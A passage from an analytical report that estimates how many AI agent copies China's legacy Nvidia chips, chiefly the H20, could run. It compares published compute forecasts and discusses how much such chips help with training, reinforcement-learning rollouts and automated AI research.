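| Writing speed (tokens/s) | 30 | 70: 0.4 | 20: 2.4 |
| Weight of the H20 | 0.36 | 0.15: 0.9 | 1.19: 4.4 |
| Usable share of chips | 80% | 50%: 1.0 | 95%: 1.9 |

Over these ranges, context length has the largest effect on the number of copies, nearly all of it through rereading. Long contexts barely slow the H20 when it writes, but rereading a million-token history after its cache is lost takes about 1,400 chip-seconds. An owner who stores caches reliably on cheap drives could therefore gain more copies than one who buys twice as many chips.

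The customers' share is a business decision and could change quickly. A company that thought automated research was about to produce results could serve the public less and use the chips for agents instead. Or it might decide that it already had enough agents. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, Dean (2025) expects a leading AI company to use only 6% of its compute for running AI researchers in 2027. At 6% of the usable time, the Chinese stock would run 0.4 million copies.

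Running each copy faster reduces the number of copies by a larger factor than the gain in speed. Serving one stream per chip raises the generation speed from 30 to 70 tokens per second, but cuts the chip's total output to a seventh. Most of the loss in copies comes from each copy using more tokens per second, and the rest from smaller batches.

The number of copies the chips can run also depends on how long the copies spend waiting. If they wrote for only a tenth of the time because they were waiting for long experiments, the same chips could run five times as many, or eight million, but together these would write no more than the original 1.6 million. Total output, about 24 million tokens per second in the reference case, is therefore a steadier measure of what the chips can do.

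All these results pool chips that belong to many companies. A developer with 100,000 H20s and the same assumptions could run about 80,000 copies.

### What published estimates would say of an H20

Dean measures most compute in H100e based on TPP, which he calls "a strong proxy for inference compute too". But his stock of AI compute includes only chips with a TPP of at least 4,000 and a performance density of at least 4. This excludes the H20, which meets neither condition, so his count of China's legacy chips includes only its A100s, A800s and H800s, which total 217,000 H100e.

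To estimate how many AI researchers a company could run, Dean switches to memory bandwidth. His unit is 3.6 TB/s, a compromise between the bandwidths of two versions of the H100, which makes an H20 worth 1.1 units. The same forecast therefore implies that an H20 is worth zero by its definition of AI compute, 0.15 by TPP, and 1.1 by bandwidth.

Dean estimates that in early 2027, 300,000 copies could each write 230 tokens per second on hardware totaling 400,000 H100e or 800,000 bandwidth units. This works out to 110 copies per 1,000 H20s by TPP, or 420 by bandwidth. These numbers are lower than those for V4-Pro because he assumes much faster copies and a far larger model, equivalent to one that uses all of its 10 trillion weights for every token.

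Dean's choice of bandwidth follows from how he models serving. He stores the weights in 4 bits on a hypothetical 2027 chip with 17.8 TB of memory, which leaves about 11 TB for caches, enough for 440 copies with 20,000 tokens of context each. Each step reads 16 TB of weights and caches, so at 720 TB/s the chip can run 45 steps a second. Using smaller batches and spreading the model over more chips makes each copy faster.

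This calculation leaves out reading new input, which is what the H20 does worst. It also allows 25 GB for each copy's cache, though the model dimensions Dean lists would require 250 GB unless many attention heads shared their keys and values. V4-Pro needs only about 0.1 GB for the same context, so a server can fit far larger batches, which makes arithmetic more likely to be the limit.

Milkweed estimates the number of AI workers from prices. Using data from METR, he estimates that $80 in API fees, which developers charge for running their models, replaced about 13 hours of expert work. That is about $6 per expert hour, or about half the hourly cost of renting an H100 on Amazon's cloud. He concludes that half an H100-hour can replace one expert hour, but only on tasks that models already solve.

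This estimate depends heavily on the rental price. At this year's spot price of about $1.90, $6 would buy three H100-hours, and an H100 would be worth a third of an expert instead of two. API prices also include the developer's profit, so neither figure measures the chip time the work took. One could also apply the method to an H20 using its rental price. At StepFun's rental prices, an H20 is worth 0.40 of an H800, much closer to the measured 0.36 than to the chips' ratio of arithmetic speed or of memory bandwidth.

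Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that OpenAI had 480,000 H100e for inference in 2025 and that GPT-5 generated about 19 trillion tokens a day. Dividing that daily output by the roughly 240,000 tokens a person would think in a workday gives 80 million workers. Dividing it by the tokens GPT-5 used on METR's tasks gives 2.4 to 24 million. Epoch's combined estimate is 7 million workers (90% confidence interval: 400,000 to 300 million), or about 15 per H100e.

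Epoch assumes that chips reach only 5 to 30% of their peak arithmetic speed during inference, and notes that a better model might track memory bandwidth directly. An H20 tends to reach a larger share of its peak than an H100, so counting it as 0.15 of an H100 would undervalue it in Epoch's method as well.

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, an essay on how much automated research might speed up AI progress, assumes that one H100 could run five automated researchers at human speed. The assumption is part of a thought experiment about future, more efficient models.

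| Estimate | Per H100 | Per H20, by arithmetic | Per H20, by measured throughput | Per H20, by bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milkweed | 2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* | 5 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 6 |
| Reference case with V4-Pro | 11 | 1.7 | 4 | 13 |
| Epoch AI | 15 | 2.2 | 5 | 17 |

The rows use different units. Epoch's digital worker does one human workday of work per day, while a copy in the reference case is a running program, regardless of how much work it does. The rows differ by a factor of seven and the H20's possible weights by a factor of eight, so the choice of weight creates about as much uncertainty as the choice of estimate.

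Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives a newer estimate based on memory. The memory shipped in AI chips through 2027 could be enough to run 33 to 171 million agents based on frontier models, or billions based on efficient open models. The H20 would rank high in a count based on memory alone.

### The chips held elsewhere

In October 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million Blackwells outside China. He gave the second figure as 6 million, but Epoch AI explains that he was counting the two dies in each Blackwell separately. If all the Hoppers were H100s and all the Blackwells B200s, China's legacy stock compares with them like this:

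*by 8-bit speed: 0.441 / (4 × 1 + 3 × 2.27) = 0.441 / 10.8 ≈ 4%*

*by bandwidth: 2.09 / (4 × 1 + 3 × 2.39) = 2.09 / 11.2 ≈ 19%*

All quantities are in millions of H100s. If half the Hoppers were H200s, the bandwidth share would fall to 17%. With the reference-case weights, the legacy stock is equivalent to about 730,000 H100s, or 7% of the total by 8-bit speed. The true share is probably lower, because Blackwells often outperform H100s by more than their advantage in arithmetic speed.

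Later totals make the stock look smaller. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100e by the end of 2025. For the end of 2026, Dean forecast a world total of 40 million H100e from all manufacturers. His forecast for 2025 was 18 million, close to Epoch's later count of about 20 million. The bandwidth shares in the last two rows assume the same ratio of bandwidth to arithmetic as in Nvidia's totals:

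| Compared with | Size (million H100e) | Legacy stock by 8-bit speed | Legacy stock by bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's totals outside China, October 2025 | 10.8 | 4.1% | 19% |
| Epoch AI's count of the same chips | 10.1 | 4.4% | 20% |
| Nvidia's other sales to the end of 2025 | 12.6 | 3.5% | 16% |
| Dean's world forecast for the end of 2026 | 40 | 1.1% | 5% |

Epoch estimates that OpenAI was using 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million, and that Anthropic was using over a million. Epoch converted OpenAI's disclosed 1.9 gigawatts into chips using Nvidia's sales mix. A separate calculation from OpenAI's spending gave 1.64 million. China's whole legacy stock was therefore equal to a quarter of OpenAI's compute by arithmetic speed, about two fifths by measured throughput, and slightly more than all of it by bandwidth.

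IFP compared new production instead of existing stocks. It estimated that without chip exports or smuggling, the US would gain 21 to 49 times as much AI compute as China from chips made in 2026. The lower ratio counts Blackwells at their 8-bit speed and the higher one at their 4-bit speed, which Hopper and Huawei chips can't match. The gap is large mainly because IFP expected China to make only 1 to 2% as much AI compute as the US.

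IFP estimated that unlimited H200 exports would have cut the US advantage to between 1.3 and 4.0 times in 8-bit terms, or between 2.1 and 6.7 times if American companies made full use of 4-bit arithmetic. (IFP's summary gives the lowest figure as 1.2, not 1.3.) Each range covers different levels of Chinese demand. IFP assumed up to $15 billion in Chinese subsidies, some smuggling of Blackwells, and H200 clusters that deliver 70% as much 8-bit training performance per dollar as B300 clusters.

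These ratios understate how much H200 exports would add to inference capacity, since IFP finds that an H200 provides about as much memory bandwidth per dollar as a B300. However, the export scenarios did not happen. Ratios for new production also exclude the H20s bought in 2024 and 2025, so they show how quickly the legacy stock is losing importance, but not how much it contributes now.

### Why a copy is not a researcher

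Epoch's figures allow a rough conversion from copies to human labour. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens to do what takes a person an hour, so an eight-hour workday of human labour takes it 0.8 to 8 million tokens. A copy that averages 15 tokens per second writes 1.3 million in 24 hours, enough for between a sixth of a workday and slightly more than one and a half workdays. 1.6 million copies could therefore do the daily work of 260,000 to 2.6 million people, on tasks the model can do. V4-Pro may need more or fewer tokens than GPT-5 for the same task.

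Much of AI research is outside that range of tasks. In October 2026, Epoch AI answered the question "Can AI automate AI R&D yet?" with "Not yet". If a model can't tell which experiments are worth running, adding copies may only produce more poor experiments. More copies can make up for a weaker model only where results are easy to check, as in speeding up a program, because then one success among many failures is enough.

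Chip owners are also limited to the models they have. The best American models are closed, so most owners of legacy chips have to use open-weight models or build their own. In testimony to a US government commission on China, Lohn (2026) lists model weights among the things China may want to steal, to help its own industry and to undercut American companies. A stolen model would make every copy on the legacy chips more capable without adding chips. But if it were much larger than Kimi K3, each group would need more than three linked servers of the older chips.

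More efficient models have a similar effect, because they let a fixed stock of chips run more copies of equal ability each year. Epoch finds that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. Some of that decline comes from more efficient models, but some comes from better chips and thinner profit margins, which don't help the owner of an old H20.

Research also depends on speed, because many steps have to wait for earlier ones, and older chips are much better at running many slow researchers than a few fast ones. Dean's AI researchers write 230 to 430 tokens per second in 2027. Eight H20-3e chips can reach 271 tokens per second if they serve a single stream, but at that speed the whole Chinese stock could run only about 70,000 copies, and its total output would fall by more than 60%.

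Many slow researchers working at once duplicate some of each other's work. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that doubling a factory's inputs can always double its output, whereas two research teams may make the same discovery, the second of which adds almost nothing. Copies of one model are especially likely to duplicate work because they tend to have the same ideas. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* acknowledges this risk but assumes that developers have solved it.

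The essay allows for other losses from parallel work by raising the number of researchers to a power below one. It uses roughly 0.7 for growth from 800 to 4,000 researchers and 0.3 for growth from 4,000 to 200,000:

*research progress ∝ (number of researchers)^λ*

These exponents are assumptions, but they determine how much the H20 count matters. With an exponent of 0.3, weighting the H20 by bandwidth instead of arithmetic multiplies the number of copies by 4.7 but would speed up research by only 60%. Weighting it by measured throughput instead of arithmetic adds 75% more copies and 18% more progress. With returns this low, even a large error in measuring inference capacity would have a modest effect on the estimated speed of research, although Somala calls that capacity "a primary determinant of the speed and trajectory of AI innovation".

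Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines a stricter limit, in which research needs both researchers and compute for experiments, and neither can fully replace the other. In one version of its formula, if the compute for experiments stayed fixed, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would raise AI software progress to only about 30 times today's pace.

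## Can the same chips also do the experiments?

An H20 trains a model only about a ninth as fast as an H800, but it can do much of the work in reinforcement learning at almost the H800's speed. How much the legacy stock adds to research therefore depends on which experiments the agents run, and on how far extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments.

### Training a model

To train a model, chips run a batch of text through it, measure how badly it predicted each token, and work backwards to calculate how every weight should change. This takes about six operations per weight for each token, compared with two for running the model. A batch can contain millions of tokens, so the chips use each weight they fetch thousands of times. This much reuse puts training far above the ridge point of any chip in the legacy stock, so arithmetic speed limits how fast the chips can train.

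Suppose an agent tests a new design by training a model with 7 billion weights on 140 billion tokens. That takes about 5.9 × 10²¹ operations. If 1,000 H800s run at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, they finish in about four hours. At the same share of their peak, 1,000 H20s need 28 hours, and their faster memory doesn't shorten the run.

Adding more H20s works less well than the arithmetic suggests, because the servers have to combine their corrections to the weights after every batch. For this model, each server would send about 28 GB, which takes 0.14 seconds on a network that carries 200 GB/s. With batches of 4 million tokens, 1,000 H20s would calculate for about 2.8 seconds between exchanges, so the exchanges would add little time. Matching 1,000 H800s takes 6,700 H20s, which would calculate for only 0.4 seconds between exchanges, while each exchange would still take 0.14 seconds. Each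 H20 would also get only about 600 tokens of the batch, compared with 4,000 for each H800. Training texts are often longer than 600 tokens, so the H20s would have to split single texts or layers among themselves, which causes more traffic.

The older chips are better for experiments than the H20. An A100 or A800 has twice the H20's 16-bit speed, and researchers still use them this way. *RL in the Wild* (2025), a study of how reinforcement learning uses hardware, ran tests on 128 A800s whose servers exchanged data at only 25 GB/s. China's A100s and A800s together have the same arithmetic speed as about 101,000 H800s.

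### Reinforcement learning is partly writing

In reinforcement learning, a model writes many attempts at a problem, called rollouts. A program or another model scores them, and a training step makes the successful ones more likely. Writing rollouts is decode work, so memory bandwidth can matter more than arithmetic speed. It also takes a large share of the chips. *OrchestrRL* (2026) trained a model with 14 billion weights on 72 H800s, using 40 for rollouts and 32 for the training step.

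Older systems used the same chips for rollouts and training, alternating between the two. Newer ones run both at once on separate groups of chips, which means training on rollouts from a slightly outdated version of the model. The two groups exchange only finished rollouts and new weights, so they don't need to be the same kind of chip or even in the same building. *RollArt* (2025) describes a typical arrangement with H800s for training and H20s for rollouts. *StreamRL* (2025) tested one with the H800s and H20s in different data centres, connected by a 10 GB/s link.

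*AREAL-HEX* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) measured the gain from this division of labour. It compared three groups of chips that each cost between $163 and $171 an hour to rent: 32 H800s, 88 H20s, and a mixed group with 24 of each. The mixed group trained on its H800s and generated rollouts on its H20s. The experiments trained Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion weights to solve maths problems.

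At equal budgets, a mix of H800s and H20s processed 1.31 to 1.50 times as many tokens per second as H800s alone, and 2.29 to 2.76 times as many as H20s alone. H800s alone produced too few rollouts, and H20s alone were too slow at training.

Yan and colleagues also list the cost of each job by chip. Their figures are labelled as dollars per token but are far too high for that, and they look like hourly prices divided by tokens per second. Converted on that assumption, they give these costs in dollars per million tokens:

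| Model size (billion weights) | Rollouts, H800 | Rollouts, H20 | Training, H800 | Training, H20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.55 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 1.43 |
| 7 | 3.17 | 1.15 | 0.85 | 2.64 |
| 14 | 9.53 | 3.53 | 2.75 | 8.61 |

The H20 is about 2.7 times cheaper than the H800 for rollouts, but the H800 is about 3.1 times cheaper for training. These ratios are the same in any unit, but they depend on rental prices of $5.28 an hour for an H800 and $1.85 for an H20. With the price difference removed, they imply that an H20 generated rollouts at about 95% of an H800's speed and trained at about 11%.

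By that measure, it takes nearly nine H20s to match one H800 in training. Yan and colleagues were surprised that five were not enough, because they list the H800 at 756 trillion operations per second, about five times the H20's speed. The usual server version of the H800 reaches 989 trillion, so even in theory it would take 6.7 H20s to match it. They also list the H800's memory bandwidth as 2 TB/s instead of 3.35. If they did test a weaker version of the chip, the H20 would do worse against the standard version in both jobs.

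The choice of model and task also favoured the H20. These Qwen models use grouped-query attention, which suits the H20 better than DeepSeek's design does, and maths problems have short prompts. Rollouts by agents that read long files would run more slowly on it.

In another of their tests, a mixed group of 32 H800s and H20s roughly matched 24 H800s and cost 32% less. At the prices above, the mixed group must have had 8 H800s and 24 H20s, so the 24 H20s did the work of about 16 H800s. Each H20 therefore did about two thirds of the work of an H800, roughly six times the fraction it did in training alone.

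China has too few H800s to use all its H20s this way. At three H20s per H800, the H800s could support about 350,000 H20s. If the A100s and A800s also did training, they could support another 300,000, assuming they train in proportion to their arithmetic speed. More than half of the H20s would still have no training chips to work with, unless rollouts became much longer relative to training.

Slow links between the groups added some delay. With a 1.5 GB/s connection, sending out each new version of the 14-billion-weight model took 113 seconds, compared with 26 seconds when all the chips were H800s. At 1.5 GB/s, sending a single copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro would take almost ten minutes.

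### Rollouts on whatever chips are available

Li, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators*, went further and spread rollouts over three clusters with different chips. Their system, CadenceRL, from StepFun and the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, keeps all training on H800s. The rollouts run on H800s, Huawei's A910X and the BI-V150 from Iluvatar, another Chinese chipmaker. The clusters share a link of only 2.5 GB/s.

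| Chip | 16-bit speed (trillion operations/s) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Cost per hour | Bandwidth per dollar an hour (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BI-V150 | 96 | 32 | 0.80 | $0.22 | 3.6 |
| A910X | 313 | 64 | 1.94 | $0.67 | 2.9 |
| H800 | 989 | 80 | 3.35 | $2.00 | 1.7 |

All three chips offer about the same arithmetic speed per dollar, but the cheaper ones offer far more bandwidth.

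Rollouts are hard to divide among chips because they differ greatly in length. A chip is most productive when it generates many short rollouts at once, and it produces much less once only a few long ones remain. It also can't switch to the newest version of the model until it has finished its old rollouts or handed them over.

CadenceRL keeps moving rollouts to avoid this. When a chip's memory fills up, the system replaces the longest rollout with shorter ones, and the long rollout waits until a chip has room for it. Once there are no new rollouts to start on the current version of the model, CadenceRL gathers the remaining long ones on the chips best suited to them, usually the H800s, so that the other chips can move on. It sends only the text between clusters, and the receiving chip recomputes the KV cache, because the cache would be too large for the link.

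On mixed chips, CadenceRL generated up to 48% more tokens per second than the best alternative system. It also cut the time within which 95% of rollouts finish by up to 64%. The cheapest rollouts came from a pool with 16 A910X chips, 16 BI-V150s and no H800s.

A100s could probably fill a similar role to the A910X, which has nearly the same speed and bandwidth, although Li and colleagues used no A100s or H20s. Their mixed-chip tests also used a model with only 8 billion weights and always had enough H800s for training. A laboratory short of training chips would gain much less from extra rollouts.

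### Can thinking replace experiments?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard economic formula to combine research labour with compute for experiments:

*F = (γ · K^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ) · L^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))*

*F* is the effective research effort, *K* is the compute for experiments, *L* is the labour of humans and AI copies, and *γ* sets the weight of compute. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If *σ* is below 1, compute and labour are complements, and the scarcer one limits *F*. If *σ* is above 1, they are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for missing experiments.

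The number of AI copies in *L* is the inference compute, adjusted for algorithmic efficiency, divided by the compute that one copy needs. Whitfill and Wu measure the compute in *L* and *K* in the same unit, but an H20 counts for more in *L* than in *K*. It is equivalent to about 0.36 of an H800 in *L* with DeepSeek's models, and 0.11 to 0.15 in *K* for ordinary training.

Suppose the capacity for running copies grows fivefold while the capacity for experiments stays the same. This is close to the difference between weighting the H20 by arithmetic and by bandwidth in the workforce estimate. If *γ* is one half and both inputs start at 1, research effort changes like this:

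| Elasticity *σ* | Copies × 1.75 | Copies × 5 | Unlimited copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 1.16 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | 1.27 | 1.67 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.32 | 2.24 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 1.35 | 2.71 | no limit |
| Perfect substitutes | 1.38 | 3.00 | no limit |

The first column of results uses the smaller increase in copies, which comes from weighting the H20 by measured throughput instead of arithmetic. The elasticity makes only a modest difference for that increase unless it is very low. It matters much more for the fivefold increase, which adds 19% to research effort at an elasticity of 0.2 and 171% at 2.58.

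The gain from more copies also depends on the starting point. If a laboratory's experiment chips sit idle because nobody has time to set up the next run, more copies would help a lot, even if the inputs are strong complements.

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that time, arithmetic became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies increased their compute per employee so much that compute and researchers looked like substitutes, with an elasticity of 2.58.

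But the largest models also grew, so an experiment near the size of the best models needed more compute. When Whitfill and Wu counted these experiments instead of raw compute, they estimated an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity near zero would make experiments and labour almost perfect complements.

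We can't tell from the data which result is right. The dataset has only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had only OpenAI's 2024 split of compute between research and training, and they applied it to every company and year. They acknowledge that this amounts to assuming the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, which makes the lower estimate especially fragile.

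That estimate is still worth taking seriously because some ideas can be shown to work only at large scale, and the scale required keeps rising. A laboratory with old chips could avoid part of the problem by studying small models and accepting that some of its findings won't carry over to large ones.

Other economists treat experiments as a likely constraint. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that compute for experiments could strongly complement research labour, though its model leaves that constraint out. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, concluded from a rough calculation that AI progress does not yet feed on itself strongly enough to keep accelerating, but that the effect is getting stronger.

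### What AI researchers expect

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. They were asked to imagine that every employee had 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human, and that the company had extra compute to run them. In this scenario, cognitive labour would grow 900-fold without taking chips away from experiments.

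Most of them said the main constraint was the time it takes to run experiments. Their estimates of how much faster AI would progress ranged from about 2 to 20 times. The most cautious thought that three years of progress would take two years, and that ten years of progress would take four or five. The most optimistic expected 60 years of progress in three years.

If progress grew as a fixed power of labour, a speed-up of 2 to 20 times from 900 times the labour would imply exponents of 0.10 to 0.44. Five times as many copies would then make progress 18 to 103% faster, which even at the upper end is well below a fivefold gain.

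The researchers disagreed most about how much the experiments themselves could improve. One estimated that removing all bugs would speed up the experimental part of a project by 5%, while two others estimated a speedup of two to five times. Estimates of the speedup from running experiments at smaller scale wherever possible ranged from 5% to tenfold. One interviewee warned that small tests can mislead, because training on human feedback may do nothing for a model as weak as GPT-2 and still work on GPT-4.

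Forethought found the five interviewees through its professional contacts and thinks they represent researchers who expect fast progress. The interviews took place in March 2024, before reinforcement learning on reasoning problems became a major part of AI development. That change probably makes the H20 more useful for experiments than they would have thought.

Some research needs little training. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026) contrasts pre-training, where testing whether a change works at scale takes a lot of compute, with improvements to prompts and to the software around a model, which agents can test with little compute. Those tests only involve running a model, so any chip that can run agents can be used for them. One of Forethought's interviewees likewise thought that abundant AI labour would help most with this kind of software and with small adjustments to finished models.

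### Would a laboratory run any copies?

Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that copies of an AI researcher compete with experiments for the same chips. It guesses that an AI company uses roughly 60% of its compute to serve customers, 30% to train the next model and 10% to run experiments. The copies would have to take chips from the experiments. If their ideas are no better than those of the best human researchers, the company should run no copies and use the chips to test the humans' ideas.

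The magazine supports this with an estimate from a Google DeepMind researcher, who thought the Gemini programme might go five times faster with ten times the compute. If the same relationship held for cuts in compute, losing half the experiment chips would slow progress by 38%. Copies running on those chips would have to make the remaining experiments 62% more productive to offset the loss.

That is a high bar but not an absurd one, since besides proposing ideas, copies can write the code for an experiment, catch its bugs and stop it early when it fails. Inference Magazine doubts this helps much, because it thinks writing code takes only a small part of a researcher's time. But OpenAI already runs almost two copies per researcher, even though it presumably has other uses for those chips.

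The argument is also weaker for a mixed stock of chips, because moving an H20 from training to agents gives up little. Per copy, it costs only a third to two fifths as much training capacity as moving an H800. The best plan for the Chinese stock is therefore to specialise. These figures keep the earlier assumption that 80% of the chips are usable and customers take half their time:

| Use of the remaining time | Copies (million) | Training capacity (thousand H800s) |
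|---|---|---|
| Every chip divides its time equally between agents and training | 1.6 | 77–88 |
| H20s run agents, all other chips train | 2.4 | 87 |

Using the H20s to run copies and the H800s for training allows 50% more copies and takes almost nothing away from training. But training is then limited to about 87,000 H800s. Moving all the H20s back to training would add the equivalent of only 67,000 to 90,000 more H800s and leave no chips to run copies. If the experiments are mostly reinforcement learning, the H20s are also useful for rollouts, so each copy again reduces the compute available for experiments.

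### How Chinese laboratories divide the work

Chinese companies seem to divide their chips along similar lines. Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* cites an unnamed Financial Times source who said that domestic chips increasingly handle inference while Nvidia's do the training. After repeatedly failing to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training and kept the Ascends for inference. If domestic chips take over more of the work for customers, companies will have more H20s free for agents and rollouts.

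A leaked transcript suggests that training chips are scarce even for the best-known laboratory. In May 2026 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, supposedly told investors that he had wanted 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model but received 16,000. He reportedly expected the shortage to last about three years. DeepSeek has not confirmed that the transcript is genuine, and a founder raising money has reason to blame slow progress on a lack of chips. But Tom's Hardware points out that the remarks fit DeepSeek's return to Nvidia for training.

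The few H200s that Beijing has let in, reportedly for training, fit the same pattern. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000, equivalent to about 67,000 H20s in arithmetic speed but only 12,000 in memory bandwidth. For a company that already has plenty of H20s, they would increase its capacity for experiments far more than the number of agents it could run.
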